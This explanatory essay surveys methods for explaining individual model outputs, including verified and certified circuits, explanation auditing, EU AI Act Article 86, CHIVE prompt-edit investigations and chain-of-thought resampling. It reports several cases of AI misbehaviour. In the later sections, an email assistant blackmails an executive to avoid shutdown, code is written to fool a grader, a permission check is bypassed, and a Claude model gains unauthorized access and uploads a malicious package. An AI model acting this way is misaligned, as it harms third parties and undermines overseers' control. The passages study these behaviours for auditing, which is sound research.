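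Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. An investigator with one suspicious output can't move on to another prompt when a graph is unhelpful, as a researcher studying how models work can. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that a safety audit using the current method could easily miss the computation that matters, so finding nothing alarming in a graph is only weak evidence that nothing alarming happened.

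### Comparing graphs of related prompts

A graph normally shows only active features, but sometimes an output depends on a feature that stayed inactive. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for familiar people. Explaining why the model answers a question may require knowing why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This comparison uses counterfactual prompts, which attribution graphs otherwise do not, and they expect pairs like this to be central to many future analyses.

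Graphs can change considerably even when the question doesn't. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added a single word, such as "please" or "banana", to the end of exam questions and compared the graphs in three small models. They labeled the quarter of features whose activations varied least "core" and the quarter that varied most "variant". On average, the influence of core features on the output changed by 40%, compared with 49% for variant features. For explaining a single output, the 40% is more important than the difference between the groups, which the researchers emphasize, because it shows that adding an irrelevant word substantially changed the effects of even those features selected for their stable activation.

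Graphs for the same concept share some features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) traces the output of a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept such as toxicity from the model's activations. Across graphs from 100 prompts per concept, the features that best predicted the probe's output appeared 6 to 21 times as often as random features. The paper describes this as a shared core with varying edges, but the ratio doesn't show how many graphs contain the core. For example, if a random feature appeared in 1% of graphs, one that was 21 times as common would appear in only 21%.

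The comparison can also be with another model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds graphs that show only how a fine-tuned model's computation differs from the original model's. These graphs suit an investigator who suspects that fine-tuning caused a behavior, but they leave out everything the original model already did.

Any comparison of two graphs needs a way to separate meaningful differences from incidental ones. After Friedman and Song edited a fact, 94.4% of the features in the new graph had not been active in the old one. They then measured how much activations changed on prompts about related facts, which the edit was supposed to leave alone, and kept only the features that had changed more than nearly all of those activations. This left only 14.0% of the graph on the side of the new answer. Someone comparing a suspicious prompt with an ordinary paraphrase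 could set a similar threshold by first making several harmless changes to the prompt and measuring how much the graph changes each time.

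## What can be proved or verified about a local explanation

Patching experiments and faithfulness scores test an explanation on particular comparison inputs, so the explanation could still fail on untested inputs. A proof can cover every input in a region, but it has to state which region, because an explanation that is accurate in one neighborhood can fail in another. The no-free-lunch theorem shows this for simple stand-in models.

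### Circuits that match the model throughout a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, find circuits with the help of a verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks. Engineers usually use verifiers to prove that no tiny change to an image can change a classifier's answer. Hadad and colleagues use one to prove that a circuit stays close to the full model. They choose inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ and put a ball of radius ε around each. In their experiments, the ball contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. A circuit *C* is input-robust if

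$$\lVert f_C(z \mid \bar{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \bigcup_{j=1}^{k} B_\epsilon(x_j)$$

Here *f*_G is the full model and *f*_C is the circuit. Everything outside the circuit (*C̄*) is fixed at the replacement values α, and δ is the largest difference allowed.

For example, suppose the model is *x*₁ + 10·ReLU(*x*₂ − 1) and the explained input is (2, 1). The circuit keeps the first term and replaces the second with 0, so it matches the model's output of 2 at the explained input. If *x*₂ rises to 1.1, the model outputs 3 but the circuit still outputs 2. With a tolerance of 0.5, the circuit is input-robust for a radius of 0.05 but not for 0.1.

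The proof works as follows:

1. Copy the circuit and fix everything outside it at α.
2. Join the copy to the full model so that both receive the same input.
3. Ask the verifier whether any input in the balls makes the two outputs differ by more than δ.
4. The verifier calculates the range of values that each part of the joined network can take. If the possible difference never exceeds δ, the circuit passes.

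In the example, a radius of 0.05 means that *x*₂ lies between 0.95 and 1.05, so the second term lies between 0 and 0.5. In a deep network, errors build up from layer to layer and make these ranges too wide. The verifier then splits the problem into cases, such as whether a particular ReLU is on or off, and bounds each case separately. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so the researchers limit the splitting to 45 seconds per question and record the answer as unknown if time runs out.

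The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time. A removal is permanent only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still matches the model. For comparison, the same search was run with a check on only the chosen images, usually three of one class. The networks classified small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) or traffic signs (GTSRB), or steered a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet).

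| Network | Components | Radius | Circuit size, images only | Circuit size, verified | Images-only circuits that hold throughout the balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| MNIST | 31 | 0.010 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

The verified circuits all hold throughout the balls because the search rejects any removal that can't be verified. They are only slightly larger than the unverified circuits, but finding one took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for an unverified one.

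The low percentages in the last column depend partly on the measure. For MNIST, the circuit's logit for the correct digit had to stay within 2 of the model's. When the researchers instead required the circuit to preserve half of the correct digit's lead over the runner-up, 73.0% of the images-only circuits held throughout the same balls. The original measure doesn't guarantee that the circuit and the model give the same answer, because another digit's logit can overtake the correct digit's.

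Larger balls require larger circuits. On MNIST, the average verified circuit grew from 14.5 of 31 components at a radius of 0.005 to 28.8 at a radius of 0.05. On TaxiNet, it reached 7.9 of 8 components at a radius of 0.01. At these larger radii, the proof covers a wider neighborhood, but the circuit is nearly the whole network and explains very little.

Even the larger balls contain few alternatives a person would care about. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.01 allows each pixel to change by about 2.5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary grayscale image. The proof therefore covers a handwritten 7 with faint noise added, but not a 7 in someone else's handwriting. For text, a small ball around the vector that encodes "sarcoidosis" would probably contain no other word's vector, so the guarantee would cover only one real prompt.

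Scale is another obstacle. The MNIST network has 10,479 parameters, while even the small Llama model in the query circuit experiments has more than a billion. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to handle larger models as verifiers improve.

### Replacement values and competing circuits

An input-robust circuit uses one fixed set of replacement values, which were zeros in these experiments. Suppose we replace the second term of the toy model with 1, a value it takes at *x*₂ = 1.1. The circuit then gives 3 at the explained input, where the model gives 2, so it fails at every radius.

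Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, patching robustness. The explained inputs stay fixed, while the replacement values range over all activations the network produces on inputs in a chosen region. The verifier again joins the circuit to the full model, but the two receive different inputs, and the model's activations on its own input replace everything outside the circuit. Of the circuits found using zeros as replacement values, 38% to 58% passed this test, depending on the network. With means, 33% to 63% passed. The verified circuits all passed and were about the same size.

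The verifier can also prove both guarantees together, allowing the input and the replacement values to vary at the same time. Someone still has to choose the regions and the tolerance.

Even a proof that covers every possible input may not identify the mechanism, as a toy network in the paper illustrates. The network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and combines six components with XOR, which returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The first component is *x*₂, the next two are both *x*₁, the fourth and fifth are both *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and the last is always 0. The pairs cancel, so the network returns *x*₂. The first component alone also returns *x*₂, and so do the second and fourth together. These two circuits share no components, yet both match the network on all four possible inputs. Enlarging the neighborhood can't settle which circuit is right, because it already includes every possible input.

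The same network shows that adding components can make a faithful circuit unfaithful. The first component alone is faithful, but the first and second together return *x*₁ XOR *x*₂. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if a circuit must have both guarantees and the regions meet two conditions. The region that supplies the replacement values must include the region of explained inputs, and any mixture of activations from two inputs in the replacement region must be a state that some input there can produce. Their search then ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without losing the guarantees.

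Real networks probably seldom satisfy the condition on mixtures. Grant and colleagues found that combining parts of two natural activations almost inevitably produces unnatural ones.

### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

Circuits for a general capability also depend on which examples the researcher happened to collect. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against small changes to that collection. Their method works with any algorithm that takes a set of examples and returns a circuit:

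1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability *p*, independently of the others.
2. Find a circuit from the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component enters the circuit.
4. Include a component if its true share of the votes is above a threshold τ, such as 95%, with high statistical confidence. Exclude it if the share of votes against it is above τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

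The guarantee holds for up to *r* changes, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The formula holds because replacing one example affects only the runs that keep that example. With a deletion probability of *p* = 0.6, 60% of runs delete it, so the replacement can change a component's vote share by at most 40 percentage points. A component with more than 95% of the votes therefore keeps more than 55%, which is still a majority. The guarantee doesn't extend to two replacements, because only 36% of runs delete both examples, so the share could fall by 64 points and the component could lose its majority.

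Anani and colleagues prove that such edits cannot reverse the majority vote on a certified component, which is weaker than their description of the certified circuit as provably unchanged. A component that had 95% of the votes keeps its majority, but its share could fall. If it falls to 56%, someone who reruns the method on the edited dataset with the same threshold would leave the component out. A component on which the method first abstained could also enter the circuit.

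The experiments on image classifiers used 50 images per class and guaranteed the explanation against one change. Those on GPT-2 small used 100 prompts per task, with guarantees covering between 8 and 59 changes. The larger numbers come from deleting each prompt with 99% probability, which leaves one prompt in an average run and none in about 37% of runs. A component selected in every run with at least one prompt would get only about 63% of the votes from those runs. Whether it passes a threshold of 85% or more therefore depends on what the algorithm returns when it has no data.

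The table shows some of the main results, with the size that gave the best accuracy for each method. Size is the fraction of neurons or edges in the circuit. ImageNet-A is a set of natural photographs selected because they fool classifiers.

| Test | Accuracy of full model | Ordinary circuit: accuracy, size | Certified circuit: accuracy, size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83, 70% | 0.95, 34% |
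| ImageNet-A | 0.07 | 0.60, 40% | 0.94, 34% |
| Indirect objects | 1.00 | 1.00, 30% | 1.00, 13% |
| Greater-than | 1.00 | 1.00, 4% | 1.00, 1% |

The language results show that much smaller circuits can be just as accurate. The image results are harder to interpret because the researchers tested each class's circuit only on images of that class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get a perfect score on crocodiles. On ImageNet-A, the full model is right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so on most of these images the circuit's answer differs from the model's. The circuit may represent the idea of a crocodile better than the model does, but it can't explain why the model got those images wrong.

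Anani and colleagues regard the missing components as spurious. In the circuit for African crocodiles, certification removes a neuron that responds to birds. Removing it makes sense if the circuit is meant to represent a concept, but it can remove the explanation of a single output. Suppose one of the 50 crocodile images also shows a bird, and the bird neuron enters the circuit only in runs that keep this image. With 60% deletion, the neuron gets about 40% of the votes and the method abstains. If the classifier made a mistake on that image, the bird neuron might be the most important component.

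To adapt the method to a single prompt, a researcher could keep that prompt fixed and fill the dataset with different counterfactual prompts for it. The certified components would then be those that keep their majority when a few counterfactuals change. This would address the choice of comparison for a single output, which the original guarantee doesn't.

| Guarantee | What can vary | What the researcher still chooses |
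|---|---|---|
| Input robustness | the input, within the balls | replacement values, radius, tolerance |
| Patching robustness | replacement values, within a region | explained inputs, region, tolerance |
| Certified circuit | up to *r* examples in the dataset | the original dataset, discovery method, replacement values, deletion rate, threshold |

### Checking an explanation from outside

All these methods require access to the model's internals. A rejected job applicant doesn't have that access, and the company may have reasons to give a flattering explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether outsiders could detect this by pooling many decisions and their explanations.

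They define an explanation of the decision on *x* as a pair: a region *R*ₓ that contains *x*, and a simple classifier *g*ₓ that is supposed to imitate the model *f* within that region. A lender might say, "We reject applicants with an income below 30 and less than two years of credit history." The region is everyone who meets that description, and the simple classifier always answers "reject". Two quantities describe such an explanation:

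$$L(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big[\,g_x(x') \ne f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\,\big], \qquad \Lambda(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big[\,x' \in R_x\,\big]$$

The local loss is the share of cases in the region where the simple classifier disagrees with the model. The local mass is the share of all cases that fall in the region. Both are measured over the distribution μ of real cases. If the lender approves 5% of the applicants who fit its description, the local loss is 0.05. If 2% of all applicants fit it, the local mass is 0.02. The locality, λ, is the smallest local mass among the lender's explanations.

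The auditor receives a random sample of cases with their decisions and explanations. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations have a local loss of at least γ, the largest error the auditor will accept. To check one explanation, the auditor needs other cases from its region.

Suppose a region holds one case in a million. On average, it takes a million random queries to find a case inside it, and there is a 37% chance that the first million contain none. It takes about three million queries to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. One case is too few to estimate the local loss well. If the true loss is 10%, the auditor needs about 100 cases to estimate it to within six percentage points, which means about 100 million queries. Until other cases from the region turn up, the data are consistent with any simple classifier that gives the right decision for the applicant, so the lender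 could have made up the explanation.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this difficulty is general. If the auditor wants an estimate within a tolerance ε, the lower and upper bounds on the number of queries are

$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1 - c_1 \epsilon}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2 \epsilon^2}\right)$$

where *c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants, and *Õ* hides constants and logarithms. For any auditing procedure limited to the first number of queries, there is a model and a set of explanations on which it fails at least a third of the time. With the second number, a simple procedure succeeds: split the sample in two and use one half to check the explanations in the other. For small tolerances, both numbers grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so regions a thousand times smaller require about a thousand times as many queries.

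The lower bound shows that combining weak evidence from many regions does not always help, but it is less useful for estimating how many queries an auditor would need. With λ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.01, the constants in the printed proof guarantee failure only up to about 130 queries, far fewer than the direct count suggests are necessary.

Regions this small can arise with few features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three nested spheres in *d* dimensions, where the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other answer on the inner and outer ones. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation consisting of a ball and a linear classifier has either a local loss of at least 1/6 or a local mass of at most 3^(1−*d*). With 14 features, that bound on the mass is less than one case in 1.5 million. They designed this example to be difficult, but they argue from published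 illustrations, rather than measurements, that explanations of image classifiers are just as local. Local explanations are more promising for tables with few columns, where a rule about income and credit history can cover many applicants.

The theorems concern models that make yes-or-no decisions, though the lower bound also applies to more complex tasks because they include such decisions as a special case. Shapley values fall outside the framework because they specify neither a region nor a simple classifier. The theorems also assume that the auditor can't choose the cases. Someone who can submit their own inputs could test 100 cases in the region directly instead of waiting for 100 million random ones. They would still need to know which inputs in the region are realistic, since the local loss is defined over real cases.

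An explanation can have a low local loss and still misdescribe how the model decides. Suppose a lender's model rejects everyone under 25, and every applicant with less than two years of credit history is under 25. The explanation "We reject applicants with less than two years of history" then has a local loss of zero, although the model doesn't use credit history. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore treat a low loss as necessary for trust but not sufficient, and conclude that a third-party auditor needs more access to the model. The verified circuits support this conclusion. The balls of inputs on which they were verified are so small that they probably contain no other real image, so outsiders could never check the circuits by sampling. Someone with the network's weights, however, can prove in less than an hour that the circuits hold.

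### The right to an explanation in EU law

The European Union's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation of an individual decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's current version of the text, the right covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, but not systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the deployer, the organization that used the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. National or EU law can make exceptions, and the article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

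The Act has applied in general since August 2, 2026, and the exceptions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* don't include Article 86, so the right formally exists already. However, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2, 2027, because an amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. The right therefore probably has little practical effect before then. Systems already in use by that date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

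Article 86 doesn't require the deployer to say what it compared the applicant with. As in the earlier loan example, a lender could truthfully blame a rejection on either a short credit history or a low income, depending on the comparison it chose. The article also gives the applicant no means of checking the answer. Under the amended Act, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation about a system through the market surveillance authorities, but the applicant can't.

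## Testing explanations of real outputs by editing the prompt

Anyone who can run a model can directly check an explanation of its output by changing the input and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies. This requires no access to the model's internals, and it works on ordinary prompts to large models, where proofs are infeasible.

### Predicting what the model would do

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, judge models' explanations of their own answers by counterfactual simulatability. By this standard, a good explanation lets someone predict what the model would do on related inputs. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too, and if it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader. The study's main measure is precision, the share of such predictions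 that turn out right:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^{*}|} \sum_{x' \in C^{*}} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x') = o(x')\big]$$

An explanation can imply answers to related questions, and its precision is the share of those questions on which the model's actual answer matches the one a reader infers. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% when there were two possible answers. GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, which implies that pork belly might be hard to find too, but it then said that pork belly wasn't.

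Language models wrote the related questions to fit each explanation. The test therefore checks each explanation only on questions relevant to it, so it can miss a cause that the explanation leaves out.

Precision also gives an explanation credit for predictions that a reader could have made without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, subtract this part:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

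The gain from an explanation is the increase in a predictor's accuracy divided by its original error rate, so a rise from 80% to 86% is a gain of 0.06/0.20 = 0.3. Across 18 models, gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The inputs were records, such as descriptions of heart patients, and the comparison inputs were real records that differed from the input in at most two facts.

Mayne and colleagues say that the validity of the test depends on the choice of comparison inputs. Changing only one fact can miss interactions between facts, artificial edits can produce medically impossible patients, and inputs far from the original test the model's other knowledge. Even with the inputs they chose, 5% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures.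 When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model had the car swerve into the men.

A small gain is hard to interpret when the predictor is a language model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) chose test items so that the explained model was right on exactly half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct answer would match the model 50% of the time. But predictors given only the task description and the possible answers matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets. On those datasets, they must have matched at least 40% of the model's errors. Adding explanations changed their predictions little, either because the explanations contained little new information or because the predictors didn't use it.

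### How CHIVE investigates a behavior

CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) is the automated method that *Would this change your answer?* uses to find and explain behaviors in ordinary conversations. For the evaluation data, it works as follows:

1. Run the model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have an investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag unexpected behaviors that occur at least 30% of the time. For each one, it writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behavior in a single response.
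3. Let the investigator edit the prompt 5 to 15 times. After each edit, the model writes 30 new responses, and a separate classifier answers the same question about each one.
4. Have an independent judge score how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and discard weakly supported investigations.

In one investigation, Gemma-3-27B explained an animation script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The investigator suspected that the parameter names caused the error, so it renamed them without changing the arithmetic.

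| Parameter names | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| `max`, `min` (original) | 87% |
| `a`, `b` | 3% |
| `a`, `min` | 17% |
| `max`, `offset` | 7% |
| `multiplier`, `offset` | 10% |
| `range`, `offset` | 20% |
| `upper`, `lower` | 57% |

The names clearly matter, and they act together like inputs to an AND gate. Replacing either one removes most of the error, while restoring `min` alone to the version with neutral names raises the error rate only from 3% to 17%. An investigator changing one name at a time in the neutral version could have concluded that neither mattered much. Small differences in the table mean little, since 7% and 10% are two and three responses out of 30.

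Other edits tested rival explanations. Removing the surrounding code left the error rate at 93%, and adding a comment that explained the parameters lowered it only to 73%. Asking Gemma to look for bugs cut the rate by half, to 43%, so the request clearly had some effect. The investigator still took this result to refute the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the code, because the error remained common. The researchers therefore score other methods only on the measured rates, not on the investigator's interpretation.

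### Three tools against a reader of the transcript

The researchers turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behavior occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They labeled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out cases in between. A predictor then received the transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true.

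Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in prose. A sparse autoencoder, the type of network used in the gender-bias experiment, lists an activation's strongest features with their labels.

Each score below is the chance that a predictor assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, measured on 1,294 claims about Gemma. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

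| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. Trying a second model, different numbers of tool calls and token positions, and an overnight search in which Claude Fable 5 tried to improve the prompts and settings produced no improvement. Testing a model that reasons before it answers didn't produce one either, and the transcript-only predictor scored 0.87 in that test.

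The tools changed Opus's yes-or-no verdict on 8% to 16% of claims, so the predictors weren't simply ignoring them. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt included a reminder that a chatbot must reply in natural language. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned whether a model can generate text, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate of the claim's probability from 0.50 to 0.25.

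In another case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from an unrelated tool's default setting. The descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default wouldn't affect the output.

The researchers' main explanation is that the tools describe what is present but not what causes what. For the natural-language autoencoder, only 3 of 479 true claims came with an explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behavior. Weaker hints were more common but added almost nothing to what the transcript already showed. The tool also made Opus predict "no effect" more often, which lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised its accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81%.

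All three tools had helped in earlier tests on models fine-tuned to hide a secret or an odd habit, where a concept active inside the model but absent from the prompt often revealed what the model was hiding. In CHIVE, the causes are usually visible in the prompt.

### What the result means for audits

Auditors often use these tools on questions that no prompt edit can settle, as Anthropic did in its report on Claude Mythos 5. In a post about *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers note that most CHIVE behaviors are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. Writing code to fool a grader is more sophisticated, and the model may represent it more distinctly. Auditors also tend to ask what a model believed or represented, rather than which edit would have changed its action. Evidence that a model represented its own behavior as concealment can be valuable even if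 it doesn't predict the effect of any edit.

But claims about beliefs usually imply a counterfactual. Hearing that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a permission check is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought otherwise. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on these tools "should only be treated as suggestive evidence". They also note that most published audits don't report what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tools added.

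Another defense of the tools is that they suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. The researchers examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behavior. They described each behavior to two older Claude models, which named the cause within their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. But the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier.

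The result doesn't extend to every method for examining a model's internals. The predictors could only read activations, because changing them would have been close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. This restriction ruled out activation patching. The researchers also didn't test attribution graphs, which at least represent connections between features.

### Who chooses the edits

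The neighborhood here consists of edits that the investigator, Opus, thought of after reading the transcripts. The researchers score the tools only on claims drawn from these edits, at most four per investigation. A tool therefore gets no credit for revealing a cause that wouldn't occur to someone reading the transcript, although reading activations could help most with such causes. The result also holds with GPT-5.5 and Gemini as predictors, so it isn't peculiar to Opus as a reader, but the edits still came from Opus.

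The researchers narrowed the neighborhood further by filtering out claims with vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once, and results that a second agent couldn't reproduce from a description of the edit. About 10% of claims failed the reproduction test, so some measured effects depended on the exact wording of an edit. The tools didn't help on the unfiltered set of 4,433 claims either, but those claims came from the same investigator.

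Results for models' explanations of themselves also differ between neighborhoods. Mayne and colleagues found that these explanations helped predict answers about similar records. On CHIVE's claims, explanations from two Qwen models helped none of five predictors. After the models were trained on CHIVE's reports, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific and confident but often wrong. The tasks and models also differ, so the choice of edits may explain only part of the contrast.

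Results similarly conflict on whether models have information about themselves that outsiders can't learn. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict the effects of removing part of a prompt or patching an activation. Models predicted the effects on themselves better than other models did. In the CHIVE experiments, however, models trained on the same data about a target model did equally well whether or not they were the target.

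### Resampling the model's reasoning

Many models write a chain of thought before they answer, but prompt edits sometimes contradict the reasons given there. Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 for a story. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. When CHIVE's investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

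The reasoning can also be the thing that an investigator varies. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut a chain of thought before and after each step and let the model continue 50 times from each point. The importance of a step is its advantage:

$$A = \Pr(\text{same final answer} \mid \text{text through this step}) - \Pr(\text{same final answer} \mid \text{text before it})$$

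In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The probability of reaching its final answer didn't change the first time, but rose from about 52% to 94% the second time, when the model found a sign error. The two sentences were similar, and language models did poorly at identifying the important steps from the text.

Advantage compares a step with what the model would otherwise have written. If every continuation would include the same calculation, that calculation has an advantage of zero even if the answer depends on it. A strong cue in the prompt can also make a whole chain of thought look unimportant. When Du and colleagues gave a small model ethical dilemmas, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the probabilities. When the prompt suggested a verdict, only 15% did, because the answer was often nearly certain before the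 reasoning began.

For agents, which take a series of actions, the score also depends on what happens to later steps. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows this with a toy agent. The agent flips a coin that affects nothing, retrieves a 0 or a 1 at random, flips another irrelevant coin, and makes a tool call that copies the retrieved number 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieved number and the tool call's. In the recorded run, both numbers were 1.

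| Step | Redraw this step and all later ones | Redraw this step, keep later chance events | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coin | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.45 |
| Second coin | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

The middle columns give Mahale's figures for the average change from the recorded outcome, and the last column applies the idea of advantage to the average outcome. Redrawing everything makes the first coin seem as important as the retrieval, because the retrieval is redrawn along with it. Keeping the later chance events fixed avoids this but can hide a real cause. In runs where the tool call reverses the number, the retrieval scores zero because its two effects cancel exactly.

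### Handwritten edits and the model's own text

A researcher can insert a sentence into the reasoning instead of resampling. For example, *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) adds hints to the reasoning of three open models to see whether their answers change. But the model might never have written the inserted sentence at that point, so its reaction may not show how its own reasoning works.

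*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in a test scenario where an email assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. They wrote some by hand, took others from different chains of thought, and got the rest by resampling the model at the insertion point until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning.

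Handwritten and borrowed sentences barely changed the blackmail rate on average. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail. Yet the model's plan shifted immediately after a similar share of handwritten (64.7%) and resampled (67.4%) sentences. This fits the researchers' view that models often ignore or soon override text that doesn't belong. But resampled sentences also refer to the details of the situation, so part of their larger effect may come from their content rather than their source.

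Removing a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model can express it again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea no longer appeared. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence hardly affected the model's decision to blackmail. Removing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. The test therefore gives little support for treating the model's talk of survival as its motive, although the researchers caution that a motive could operate without appearing in the text.

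They also transplanted reasoning between prompts, much as activation patching transplants internal states. They took chains of thought that a model had written after seeing a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", but that never mentioned the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by longer and longer portions of this reasoning. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, so no single sentence accounted for the hint's influence.

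Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, keep the response fixed to avoid the randomness of generating new ones. They run the model on the same response under two prompts and compare the probabilities it gives to each next token. One prompt contained a suggestion that a story's author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but a search of 500 responses found only 113 that acknowledged it. For Gemma-4-E4B, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.6%, and the search found 4 acknowledgments. Much of the suggestion's influence passed through the question's tokens and through spaces and punctuation, where someone reading the reasoning would not see it.

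Keeping the response fixed lets the method detect small changes in the model's predictions at each word, which would be hard to detect if the responses were worded differently. But it also forces the model to continue text it might not have written under the other prompt. Im and colleagues partly address this by using responses from both prompts. To find out how often editing the prompt would change the final answer, an investigator still has to let the model write new responses.

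## An audit of one incident: Claude Mythos 5 and the uploaded package

Transcript edits can also help explain a harmful action that a model has taken in the real world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) examines four incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to the public internet. The investigators edited and resampled the transcript, questioned the model and read its activations.

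### The incident and the first explanation

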